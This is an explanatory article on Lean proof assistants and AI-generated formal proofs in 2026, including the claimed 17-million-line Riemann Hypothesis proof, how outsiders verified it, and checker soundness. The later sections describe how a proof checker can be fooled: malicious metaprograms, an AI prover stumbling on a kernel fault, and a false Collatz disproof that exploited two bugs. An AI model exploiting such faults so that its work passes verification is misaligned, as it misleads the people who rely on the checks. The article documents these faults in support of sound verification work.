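# Whether people can understand and trust AI-generated mathematics that only machines have checked

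## What a machine-checked proof is

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument written in a language precise enough for a computer program to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones by a stated rule. Until recently, people wrote nearly all such proofs, slowly, and mostly for theorems they already understood. In 2026, AI systems began to produce them in bulk, including some proofs with millions of lines that no person has read in full. Mathematicians therefore have theorems whose proofs pass every available check but that nobody can yet fully explain, and they disagree about what such results are worth.

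A theorem is a statement that somebody has proved. Its proof derives it from statements that mathematicians already accept. Those statements were derived from earlier ones, and the chain ends in axioms, which mathematicians assume without proof. The usual list has nine axioms, including that a set with no elements exists. In practice, mathematicians write informal proofs in ordinary mathematical prose instead of writing out the whole chain, and they leave out whatever a trained reader can supply.

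The theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even has a short informal proof. A number is even if it is twice some whole number. Let *a* and *b* be even, so that *a* = 2*r* and *b* = 2*s*. Then *a* + *b* = 2*r* + 2*s* = 2(*r* + *s*), which is twice a whole number. The proof covers every case, while examples such as 4 + 6 and 10 + 12 would only illustrate the pattern. It assumes without proof that *r* + *s* is a whole number and that a common factor can be moved outside a bracket.

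A formal proof states every step in a precise language and justifies each one by a rule, an axiom or an earlier theorem. This makes formal proofs long. According to *Beweisprüfer und KI*, an article in the German science magazine Spektrum, deriving 2 + 2 = 4 from the usual axioms takes more than 26,000 steps. Formal proofs of serious theorems became practical only with software that fills in routine steps and with libraries of results that an author can cite.

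### Statements as types, proofs as programs

The best-known AI proofs of 2026 use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013. Its users have built Mathlib, a shared, human-reviewed library of definitions and theorems. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician at Bonn, told Spektrum that Mathlib covers almost everything students learn in an undergraduate mathematics degree.

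Every expression in Lean has a type, which is a label for the kind of thing it is. The number 2 has the type `Nat`, for natural number. The function that adds 3 to a number has the type `Nat → Nat`, because it takes a natural number and returns one. Programming languages use types to catch mistakes. If a programmer gives that function a word instead of a number, the type check fails before the program runs.

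Lean applies the same idea to mathematics. A statement such as 2 + 2 = 4 is itself a type, and the members of that type are its proofs. Proving the statement means writing an expression of that type. A proof of "if *p* then *q*" is a function that turns any proof of *p* into a proof of *q*. A proof of "there is a number with this property" is a pair consisting of a number and a proof that the number has the property. Logicians call this match between statements and types, and between proofs and programs, the Curry–Howard correspondence. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the right type, which can be done mechanically.

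The textbook that the Lean project publishes, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, includes the theorem about even numbers. With the variables renamed, it comes to this:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_plus_even (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) :=
  match ha, hb with
  | ⟨r, hr⟩, ⟨s, hs⟩ =>
    ⟨r + s, by rw [hr, hs, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines `IsEven n` to mean that there exists (`∃`) a number `k` with `n = 2 * k`. The next two lines are the formal statement. Given numbers `a` and `b`, a proof `ha` that `a` is even and a proof `hb` that `b` is even, the theorem returns a proof that `a + b` is even. Everything after the second `:=` is the proof.

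The `match` line splits the two given proofs into their parts. Each proof is a pair, so `ha` yields a number `r` and a proof `hr` that `a = 2 * r`, and `hb` likewise yields `s` and `hs`. The last line builds the pair that the theorem requires for `a + b`. Its first half is the number `r + s`. The command `rw`, short for "rewrite", constructs the second half, a proof that `a + b = 2 * (r + s)`. It replaces `a` with `2 * r` and `b` with `2 * s`, then multiplies out the right-hand side using a library theorem named `Nat.mul_add`. Both sides are then `2 * r + 2 * s`, which completes the proof. If the author had typed `r * s` instead of `r + s`, the two sides would not have matched and Lean would have reported an error.

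Commands like `rw` are conveniences for building the final expression. A small part of Lean, the kernel, then checks that expression, however it was built. The expression cites earlier theorems by name instead of copying in their proofs. According to the lecture notes *Introduction to Lean*, this makes a library of 283,000 theorems feasible.

An author who has a statement without a proof can write `sorry` where the proof should go. The Lean tutorial by ZIB (2024), a research institute in Berlin, introduces the even-numbers theorem that way before filling the gap. Miller and rzeta0 (2024) establish in an exchange on Lean's chat forum that `sorry` invokes a special axiom from which any statement follows, and that Lean logs a warning wherever it occurs. Authors can also declare their own axioms, and the Lean textbook shows how a careless one leads to a proof that 1 = 0. Anyone who assesses a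 formal proof therefore asks which axioms it used.

Lean also treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. Once a proof is complete, "it doesn't matter what the proof is," in the textbook's words, because later work needs only the fact that one exists. Lean can therefore check many proofs in parallel, without using the details of one to check another. Later theorems can also rely on an ugly proof of ten thousand lines as well as they could on an elegant one of ten.

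### How AI systems produce formal proofs

A computer can help find a proof or verify an existing one. AI provers combine the two in a loop. A language model receives a formal statement and writes a candidate proof in Lean, which then checks it. If a step fails, Lean returns an error message, the facts established so far and the goal still open, and the model uses these to repair the proof or try another approach. If the proof passes, later attempts can cite the theorem. Large theorems go through this loop as a tree of smaller statements that the model proves one at a time.

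Language models make mistakes, including confident and well-written ones, so it may seem odd that their output could be reliable. The reason is that the reliability of what survives depends mainly on the checker. Suppose that a fraction *p* of a model's attempts are valid proofs and that the checker accepts all of them. Suppose also that, through some fault, the checker accepts a fraction *ε* of the invalid attempts. Then the share of invalid proofs among the accepted ones is

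(1 − *p*)*ε* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*ε*).

With a perfect checker, *ε* is zero and no accepted proof is invalid, however rarely the model succeeds. A weak model only takes longer to produce a valid proof. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts and the checker errs once in a million, about one accepted proof in a thousand is invalid. If the model's success rate drops to one in a million, about half are. The loop therefore needs a checker whose faults are far rarer than the model's successes, which is why kernel design gets so much attention.

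The loop works on formal statements, but mathematicians have written nearly all of mathematics in prose. Autoformalisation is the use of machines to translate that prose into formal code. Translating by hand is very slow, and van Doorn estimates in Spektrum that one textbook page takes several days or even weeks when the library already contains the concepts it uses. Thomas Hales turned to formal proof after referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Formalising that proof took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines, according to The Indian Express. Hales now calls autoformalisation "a practical reality in 2026".

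The largest published example of the method is a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. *Mathematics in Lean*, a textbook written for an earlier version of the language, states the theorem in a couple of lines and jokingly gives `sorry` as the proof. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how the AI company Anthropic's Claude models took 11 days to replace such a `sorry` with 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. The models followed a simplified version of the proof that Andrew Wiles published in 1995, so the mathematics was not new.

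Anthropic describes the loop at scale. The first attempts failed because the agents (copies of the model working in parallel) lost track of the state of the project. The run succeeded after the team moved to a platform called Prove2Me, which maps the theorem statements and their dependencies so that each agent can see what to attempt next. The agents proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them. About 7 per cent of the substantive lines in the final proof came from the failed attempts. People occasionally set priorities, but according to Anthropic's accompanying technical report, they wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

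These are a company's claims about its own product. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been leading a multi-year community effort to formalise the same theorem, reviewed the code. Anthropic quotes him as saying that the code proves the theorem from nothing but the axioms of mathematics.

The Fermat formalisation was one of several AI results in mathematics that year. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in February AI models solved more than half of the ten research-level questions in a challenge called First Proof. On 20 May OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem about distances between points in the plane. Anthropic published the Fermat formalisation at the start of September. On 8 September, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026),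 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October. On 20 November, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with Claude, and the proof was 17 million lines of Lean.

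### Checking without following

For most of the history of mathematics, the only way to check a proof was to follow it. A referee read the argument, filled in the skipped steps and judged whether each one held. Doing this properly also gave the referee some idea of why the theorem was true. Mathematicians do cite theorems whose proofs they have not read, and Hales's referees could not fully check the long computer calculations in his proof, but someone had usually followed each part of a proof.

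Proof assistants had weakened the link between proving a result and understanding it before AI systems wrote much Lean. Tao, the UCLA mathematician and Fields medallist, observed that a contributor to a collaborative Lean project can prove one lemma without fully understanding the global structure of the proof, while those who do understand it need not know the mechanics of Lean. The understanding in those projects was divided among people, but there may be parts of the AI-written proofs that no person understands. Alpöge does not yet understand every argument in the proof he released, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

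When a proof can be checked without anyone following it, a verdict of "correct" no longer covers everything that a careful reader used to establish in one reading. Four questions are now separate: whether the proof is valid, whether it proves the right statement, whether anyone understands it, and who is responsible for it.

Lean checks that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement is faithful, meaning that it matches what the informal question meant. If you change only the 2 in the first line of the even-numbers code to a 3, Lean still accepts the proof, but the theorem is now about multiples of three and still has "even" in its name. This mistake is easy to see, but a statement in research mathematics can depend on hundreds of definitions, and the first challenge that Topos Institute (2026) lists for large-scale autoformalisation is "Is the formalization the same?" When the Lean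 and Mathlib communities endorsed the Riemann proof the day after its release, they certified "both the statement and the proof", according to a quotation in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so their endorsement covered both faithfulness and validity.

Understanding takes more than either. Someone who understands why the sum of two even numbers is even can see that the same argument works for numbers other than 2, and can predict, before running the altered code, that it will pass. Knowing only that Lean accepted the original gives no basis for that prediction.

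Accountability concerns which people or institutions must give reasons for a result, and which bear the consequences if it turns out to be wrong. An author's name on a paper used to settle most of this. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational really*, imagines an AI that picks its own problems and has its solutions autoformalised, and concludes that there would be "nothing for a human to take credit for or responsibility for". His argument assumes there is no serious doubt about correctness. It leaves open who would be accountable if an engineer relied on such a theorem and the formal statement turned out to mean something else.

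## The 2026 Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

On Friday 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note on his personal website announcing a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis (RH). The proof itself was in 14 archive files of Lean code posted with the note, and he published no conventional paper. Mathematicians had to find out whether he was right without reading the argument, and they made substantial progress within two days.

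### What the hypothesis claims

The Riemann zeta function takes in a complex number and returns another one. A complex number has the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is a square root of −1, and mathematicians call *a* its real part. When the real part of *s* is greater than 1, the function is an infinite sum:

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

A standard method extends the zeta function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. These zeros are called trivial because they are easy to find. The Riemann Hypothesis is the claim that every other zero has real part one half, which would put them all on one vertical line in a plot of the complex numbers.

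Bernhard Riemann cared about the zeros because his formula for counting primes uses them. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reports that a standard estimate of the number of primes among the first trillion whole numbers, about 37.6 billion, is off by only 38,262. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if RH is true, the error for primes up to *x* is always smaller than √*x* · ln *x* / 8π, once *x* is at least 2,657. At a trillion this allows an error of about 1.1 million, and the same guarantee holds for numbers too large for anyone to check.

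The generalised Riemann Hypothesis (GRH) makes the same claim about a family of similar functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Each comes from putting a repeating pattern of coefficients into the sum. The pattern 1, 0, −1, 0, for instance, gives

*L*(*s*) = 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

The zeros of this function control how evenly the odd primes split between those that leave remainder 1 and those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. If every coefficient is 1, the result is the zeta function, so a proof of GRH also proves RH.

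### From October to the release

In August 2026 Anthropic said that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. According to Freedom Bunker, the company said it did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof of RH. On 6 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the real parts of the zeros all stay below some fixed number smaller than 1. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, said in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he had never expected to see even this weaker result proved in his lifetime.

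Alpöge's note includes a timeline of the roughly six-week effort, which he says Claude compiled. It begins on 6 October with the entry "Stepanov determinant". thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, takes this to mean OpenAI's announcement. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) dates the start of Alpöge's own serious work to the same day. By 20 October he and Claude had tried several approaches and turned to the distribution of primes. They fitted the pieces together late on Sunday 15 November, and the last entry, for 16 November, reads only "GRH".

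He then waited four days. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and he asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce the result. He posted it the day after trading began. In the note he called the timing "horrible" and rejected the "obvious cynical view" of it.

He credits himself with directing the work and Claude with most of finishing it. He had intended to work on RH since he was a student. He writes that he had Claude and himself combine "two quite different ideas present in a toy setting", a simplified problem, and that he guided the work to the right full-scale counterpart. He says Claude outpaced him from there.

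The one step he describes in any detail starts from Sergei Stepanov's proof of a version of RH for function fields, which are number systems where polynomials play the part of whole numbers. The problem reduces to bounding the number of solutions of an equation. Stepanov constructs a polynomial that is zero many times at every solution, just as (*x* − 1)³ is zero three times at *x* = 1. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats. If there are *N* solutions and each counts *m* times, then *N* × *m* is at most *D*, so *N* is at most *D*/*m*, and a larger multiplicity *m* gives a tighter bound for the same *D*.

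Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity. Mathematicians detect it in a polynomial by differentiating, but nobody knows how to differentiate the number 12 in a way that would reveal something similar. Alpöge says that ideas from the toy setting led him and Claude to theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift mimicking multiplicity. Claude then suggested chaining together about √*X* lifts for a sum over primes up to *X*, or a million lifts for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge expected this to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

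Outsiders cannot check this division of labour, because Alpöge has not released his prompts or said how much computing power he used, according to a Wall Street Journal article that appeared in Hindustan Times as *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement did not name the version of Claude, and Anthropic declined to comment to the Journal. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, so his praise of it deserves some caution, but he had little to gain by admitting how much of the proof he had not mastered. He wrote that he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". The gaps in his knowledge include higher-rank automorphic forms, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). These are highly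 symmetric functions of the general kind on which theta lifts operate, so they matter to the proof.

The code runs to 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Understanding AI estimates that this is probably more than all the Lean that people have ever written. Someone who read one line every five seconds for eight hours a day would need more than eight years to finish.

Many reports said that Claude had also produced 250,000 pages of prose. The figure is most likely real, but it rests on Alpöge's word alone. In his note, he says he decided to present only Lean because posting a "massive unreadable travesty of 'slop'" would be inappropriate. In a footnote, which Freedom Bunker quotes, he adds, "I of course amused myself, and hit 250,000+ pages." The tone is jokey, but the sentence describes something he did, and the Journal took it that way. The length is also plausible, because a prose version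 about as long as the 17.4 million lines of code would fill 250,000 pages at about 70 lines a page. His word "hit" leaves open whether the document was ever complete.

### How outsiders checked it

The public record of the checking comes mainly from two sources. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a log of his tests and updated it as they finished. The Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement on 21 November, endorsed by the Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops Lean, and by the Mathlib Initiative. Both organisations have a stake in Lean's reputation, so it is useful that Sutherland published his own results.

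Sutherland compiled the library by running Lean over all 175,187 files in order, and got no errors. Dozens of other people rebuilt it, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026). If the code does not circumvent Lean's checks, a build without errors shows that every step follows from earlier ones. Repeating the build elsewhere rules out a proof that works only because of something peculiar to the author's computer. The library's only direct dependency is Mathlib, so the checkers did not have to vet other people's packages.

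But a clean build is weaker evidence when nobody has read the source. Lean is also a programming language, so a Lean file can do things other than state theorems. *Verifying leangoppa* (cr.yp.to, 2023), the instructions for a much smaller project, warns that malicious code anywhere in the project could spoil the verification. An AI system that keeps trying things until Lean accepts one could also hit on a fault in Lean by accident. Most of the remaining checks deal with these risks, or with the possibility that the code proves something other than RH.

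#### Is it the right theorem?

Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, and the definitions that fix the statement's meaning could be anywhere in the 17 million lines. But the checkers could compare it with Mathlib's formal statement of RH, which people had written before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe that formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work on the zeta function. The Mathlib statement is that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of *s* is one half.

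Two independent comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches this statement, including its definitions. This rules out a proof that redefines "zeta function" or "zero" in its own files. It doesn't establish that Mathlib's definition matches what Riemann meant, but that definition is short and people can read it. Sutherland also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to RH. These derivations should fail if the formal statement is too weak.

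The tools compared five main theorems, including results on GRH. These results cover every Dirichlet L-function, but not the wider families of L-functions that mathematicians sometimes include under GRH. Alpöge did not claim more than this. He wrote only that he expected the Extended Riemann Hypothesis, which is broader, to follow "with more time". The certification in the joint statement, as Mint quotes it, names only the Riemann Hypothesis, so the evidence for GRH is Sutherland's log.

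#### What does it assume?

A proof could also assume the theorem it claims to prove, using an added axiom or a `sorry` deep in the files. Lean tracks every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by intermediate results, so Sutherland could audit all five theorems without searching the files himself. They use only Lean's three standard axioms, which ordinary work in Mathlib also uses. This rules out a hidden assumption, provided the list of axioms is correct. A malicious file might tamper with that list, which is one reason to repeat the check outside the program that built the code.

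#### Would another checker agree?

When Lean compiles a file, it sends each finished proof to its kernel and stores the result. Replaying means giving the stored proofs to a kernel again, without running the commands that built them. If a command in the source had stored a bogus theorem without a proper check, the replay would expose it.

Reports differ on how far the checking had got by 22 November. According to unwire.hk, all the modules (Lean's name for its files) had passed the kernel replay. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, says the official kernel's re-check of the full export and an end-to-end test were still running. Both accounts can be right, because replaying the modules and checking the complete export are separate jobs. Menow's *Claude face à Riemann* also says some full replays were unfinished when Sutherland updated the log that afternoon,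 though an independent rebuild had already been recorded.

The export is a copy of the proof with all executable code removed. It contains definitions, statements and proof expressions, which a checker only has to read, so malicious code in the original files cannot act on the checker. This matters more than usual when a proof is too long to inspect, because people don't need to know what the source files might do.

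Checkers other than Lean's official kernel also accepted the proof. Nanoda, written in Rust, accepted the full export in about 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in just over three. Lean4lean, written in Lean itself, accepted all 175,187 modules. Its checks of five modules first stopped at a limit on the number of computation steps, before reaching a verdict, and it accepted those modules once Sutherland raised the limit.

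The value of this repetition depends on the programs having different faults. According to an overview from Lean (2026), disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. In this case, the programs agreed. According to Mint, the joint statement also says that formal proofs establish that neither con-leche nor a related checker, con-ron, can accept an incorrect proof.

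Understanding AI concludes that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs have unnoticed bugs. That is about right for the steps of the argument, but it leaves out the risk of a mistake in Mathlib's definition, which adding more checkers would not reduce.

### What counts as confirmed

Several news reports said that no outsider had checked the result, which was true on 20 November. Freedom Bunker reported that no outside mathematician had vouched for it, and that number theorists still had to confirm that the final theorem was really the Riemann Hypothesis. The Hindustan Times article with Keating's comments said that Alpöge's peers had yet to check the proof. These reports became out of date on 21 November, when the joint statement certified both the formal statement and the proof, though it did not claim that anyone had followed the argument.

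Timing is less of an excuse for TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*, which reports that the proof had passed extensive automated checks by 25 November but tells readers not to regard it as a confirmed solution. That advice makes sense only if "confirmed" means that mathematicians have understood the argument, which they had not. If it means that people other than the author have good reason to think the theorem true, the proof had met that standard four days earlier.

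Work on the proof soon moved from checking it to shortening it. On 25 November a team at Anthropic released a version of 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Alpöge had predicted in his note that others would massively simplify the argument, "likely immediately".

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but it will consider an award only after the solution has appeared in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since then, and the solution has won "general acceptance in the global mathematics community". Posting code on a personal website does not start the two-year wait. Even if a paper had appeared at once, the institute could not have considered the prize before late 2028. Its website still listed the problem as "Unsolved" on 22 November, although its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement one of "historic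 significance", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

A few hours after Alpöge's release, a second attempt at the same problem appeared online. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on it for nearly 12 years without using AI. His 940-page draft, *The Music of the Primes*, aims for a wider result than Alpöge's, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, because it concerns Hecke L-functions, a family that includes Dirichlet L-functions. Masullo and his former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford, had planned to work on the text for another year. Conrad said they released it early because silence would have encouraged the belief that human creativity needs AI.

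Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, citing The New York Times, reports that Conrad also described the argument as credible and without major gaps. That is hard to reconcile with page 522 of the draft, where Masullo left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie, which a proof of RH has to establish. He acknowledged that the paper was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission".

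The draft is in ordinary mathematical prose, which a proof checker cannot accept or reject, so readers have to judge it. Ravi Vakil, the Stanford mathematician who had posted it on his blog, added an update about eight hours later saying that several people had reported problems in the argument, which they had found with the help of AI models.

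## What a proof checker guarantees and how it can fail

Readers found the problems in Masullo's draft by reading his prose. Nobody can do that with 17 million lines of Lean, so confidence in Alpöge's proof depends on how likely the checking programs are to accept something false. In July 2026, four months before Alpöge released his proof, Lean's official kernel and an out-of-date copy of nanoda both accepted a false proof. Nanoda is one of the independent checkers that later accepted Alpöge's proof.

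### Soundness and the trusted base

A proof checker is sound if every theorem it accepts follows from the axioms by the rules. A soundness bug is a fault that lets it accept one that doesn't. Such a bug can affect far more than one theorem, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. Suppose a checker has accepted both a statement A and its negation. Since A holds, "A or B" holds for any statement B. But the negation rules out A, so B must hold, even if B is the Riemann Hypothesis or its opposite. In Lean, a contradiction takes the form of a proof of `False`, a type with no members, and people who report soundness bugs usually include such a proof to demonstrate the bug.

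A checker can also err by rejecting valid proofs. This wastes time, but it doesn't let a false theorem through.

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted theorem to be true. For a Lean proof, it includes the axioms, the rules of Lean's type theory, the program that applies those rules, the compiler that turned the program into machine instructions, and the hardware. It doesn't include the AI model that found the proof.

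Proofs about a program can depend on software outside the kernel, as an incident in April 2026 showed. Ten AI agents had built lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression software, and proved in Lean that it behaved correctly. In a blog post, *log who watches the watchers*, Kiran Gopinathan reported two bugs that the proofs had not prevented. One could make the program stop responding, and nobody had written a specification that ruled it out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports Lean programs while they run. In a Hacker News thread (bumbledraven, 2026), a commenter objected to the post's alarming tone because the runtime is separate from the kernel and no proof had turned out to be wrong. Both points are correct, but the proofs about lean-zip assumed a working runtime.

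### Why the kernel is small

Most of Lean is outside the kernel. A much larger component, the elaborator, runs commands such as `rw` and builds the proof expression. Authors can extend it with their own programs, called metaprograms. Bugs in this code don't endanger soundness, because the kernel still checks the result.

This design follows the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. A proof assistant meets the criterion if a small, separate program can check its proofs. People then have to audit only that program, no matter how the proof was found.

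The teaching notes *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describe two common ways to build such a system. In one, which Isabelle uses, a program can create a theorem only by calling a few trusted functions. In the other, which Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) use, the system produces a certificate, the proof expression, which a checker validates afterwards. Anyone can store, copy or replay a certificate, so outsiders can write their own checkers for it. The notes add that either design can still be unsound, because a mistake in the small trusted part undermines everything built on it.

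Besides its fixed rules for functions and types, the kernel relies on axioms. The three standard ones are these:

- Propositional extensionality (`propext`) treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- Quotient soundness (`Quot.sound`) applies when an author sorts objects into groups and treats each group as a single new object. It makes members of the same group equal, just as 1 and 13 are the same hour on a twelve-hour clock.
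- Choice (`Classical.choice`) produces a member of any type that has at least one, without saying which.

Together they imply that every statement is either true or false, which most mathematicians take for granted but Lean's basic rules do not provide.

### Why every guarantee is relative

Even a checker with no programming errors would be useless if its rules and axioms contradicted each other. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine can check, can prove its own consistency. So if Lean's rules and axioms are consistent, that can't be proved in Lean itself.

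The argument starts with a sentence G that amounts to "this system contains no proof of G". If the system contained a proof of G, it could verify that proof and so prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G. This reasoning is simple enough for the system to carry out itself, so it can prove "if this system is consistent, then there is no proof of G". The second half of that statement is G. If the system could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which no consistent system can do.

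A proof of consistency from inside would be poor reassurance anyway, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency.

Mathematicians can still prove that one system is consistent if another is. Mario Carneiro did this for Lean, using the usual axioms of set theory plus the assumption that some inaccessible cardinals exist. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the standard operations of set theory, and the usual axioms can't prove that they exist. A preprint of *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) cites this result and notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version of the language, over its entire release history.

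That record is less impressive than it sounds, because few people had a reason to attack Lean 3. But Carneiro's consistency result helps separate two ways Lean could fail. The theory could be inconsistent, but then so would a version of set theory that mathematicians have studied for decades, and no change to the code would help. Or the kernel could fail to follow the theory, which a programmer can correct. The soundness bugs described below were failures of the second kind.

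### Independent checkers

Programmers can guard against kernel bugs by writing another kernel, as Chris Bailey did with nanoda and Carneiro did with lean4lean. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) describes his checker as the first complete alternative to the official C++ kernel for Lean 4. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20 to 50 per cent longer than the official kernel.

In January 2026 Joachim Breitner opened the Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that runs every available checker on the same test files. Some contain valid proofs, and others contain invalid proofs that a sound checker must reject. All the files are exports, which are nearly unreadable. A participant in the chat discussion archived as Breitner (2026), *Lean Kernel Arena*, found that the export for the theorem *n* + (*m* + 1) = (*n* + *m*) + 1 has 572 lines. Writing the tests soon exposed faults in nanoda and lean4lean.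 Breitner also added a deliberately simple kernel of his own and promised a drink to anyone who could find a flaw in it.

The arena had five checkers in February and 36 entries by late November. They include programs in Haskell, COBOL and even TeX, the typesetting language. These are the results that Lean published for the official kernel and four of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof:

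| Checker | Language | 97 invalid proofs | 150 valid proofs | Processor time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | 97 rejected | 150 accepted | 34 min |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 rejected | 148 accepted, 2 declined | 16 min |
| lean4lean | Lean | 97 rejected | 143 accepted, 7 rejected | 40 min |
| con-leche | Lean | 94 rejected, 3 declined | 144 accepted, 6 declined | 17 min |
| con-ron | Rust | 94 rejected, 3 declined | 144 accepted, 6 declined | 10 min |

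A checker declines a test if it crashes, runs out of time or doesn't support a feature the test uses. None of the five checkers accepted an invalid proof. Lean4lean's seven wrong answers were all rejections of valid proofs, including a large proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations.

Nine of the arena's 36 entries accepted at least one invalid proof. A perfect score shows only that a checker handles the faults that somebody has thought to test for.

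The tests themselves also have a problem, because Lean has no complete written specification of what a checker should accept. The arena therefore leaves the expected answer open for another 30 tests. Breitner asked in the discussion whether the specification is "simply the official kernel", including its oddities. If programmers settle unclear cases by copying the official kernel, they will also copy its mistakes.

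### Checkers with their own correctness proofs

A proof about a checker's code can rule out whole classes of faults, including some that testing would miss. Because the checker lean4lean is written in Lean, Carneiro was able to prove in Lean that parts of it are correct. The work exposed a soundness bug, which developers then fixed.

According to the joint statement on the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron go further, because formal proofs show that neither can accept an incorrect proof. A program that rejected every proof would also meet this guarantee, so the arena's results for valid proofs are still needed to show that the two checkers are useful.

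Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what any such correctness proof can establish. Suppose somebody proved in Lean, from the three standard axioms alone, that a checker for the whole of Lean never accepts a proof of `False`. Since the checker would accept any genuine proof of `False`, this result would prove in Lean that Lean is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, such a proof can exist only if Lean is inconsistent.

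A correctness proof written in Lean is therefore limited. It can show that the checker accepts only what Lean's rules allow, but this leaves open whether the rules are consistent. To show that accepted theorems are true, the proof must either assume more than Lean's rules provide, such as the existence of another inaccessible cardinal, or apply to a checker that handles only part of the language.

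A correctness proof is also about a mathematical description of a program, while a computer runs machine code. For con-ron, the description has to specify what Rust programs do, and if a detail is wrong, the proof may not apply to the program people run. The compiler and the processor stay in the trusted base unless somebody has verified them too.

Something also has to check the correctness proof. One of the arena's valid test files is named after con-leche and presumably contains its code and correctness proof. The official kernel, nanoda and con-leche itself all accept the file. Con-leche's acceptance adds no evidence that the proof is correct, because an unsound checker might well accept a bad proof of its own soundness.

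### The soundness bugs of 2026

Several people found faults in Lean with the help of AI in the summer of 2026. Patrick Hulin used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find one that let a malicious metaprogram make the kernel accept any statement as a theorem. Lean (2026) released a fix on 22 July. The attack worked only if the metaprogram ran in the same process as the kernel, where it could already do harm in cruder ways. It didn't work against comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources. Comparator checks a submitted proof against a statement of the theorem that the user already trusts.

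A more serious bug emerged within days. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an apparent AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by three and add one. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have neither proved the conjecture nor found an exception. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

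Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained what happened in a post-mortem, which skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length. The kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated type definitions. The old version of nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated fault made it wrongly accept some expressions. The false proof exploited both faults by putting one of those expressions in the part the kernel didn't check.

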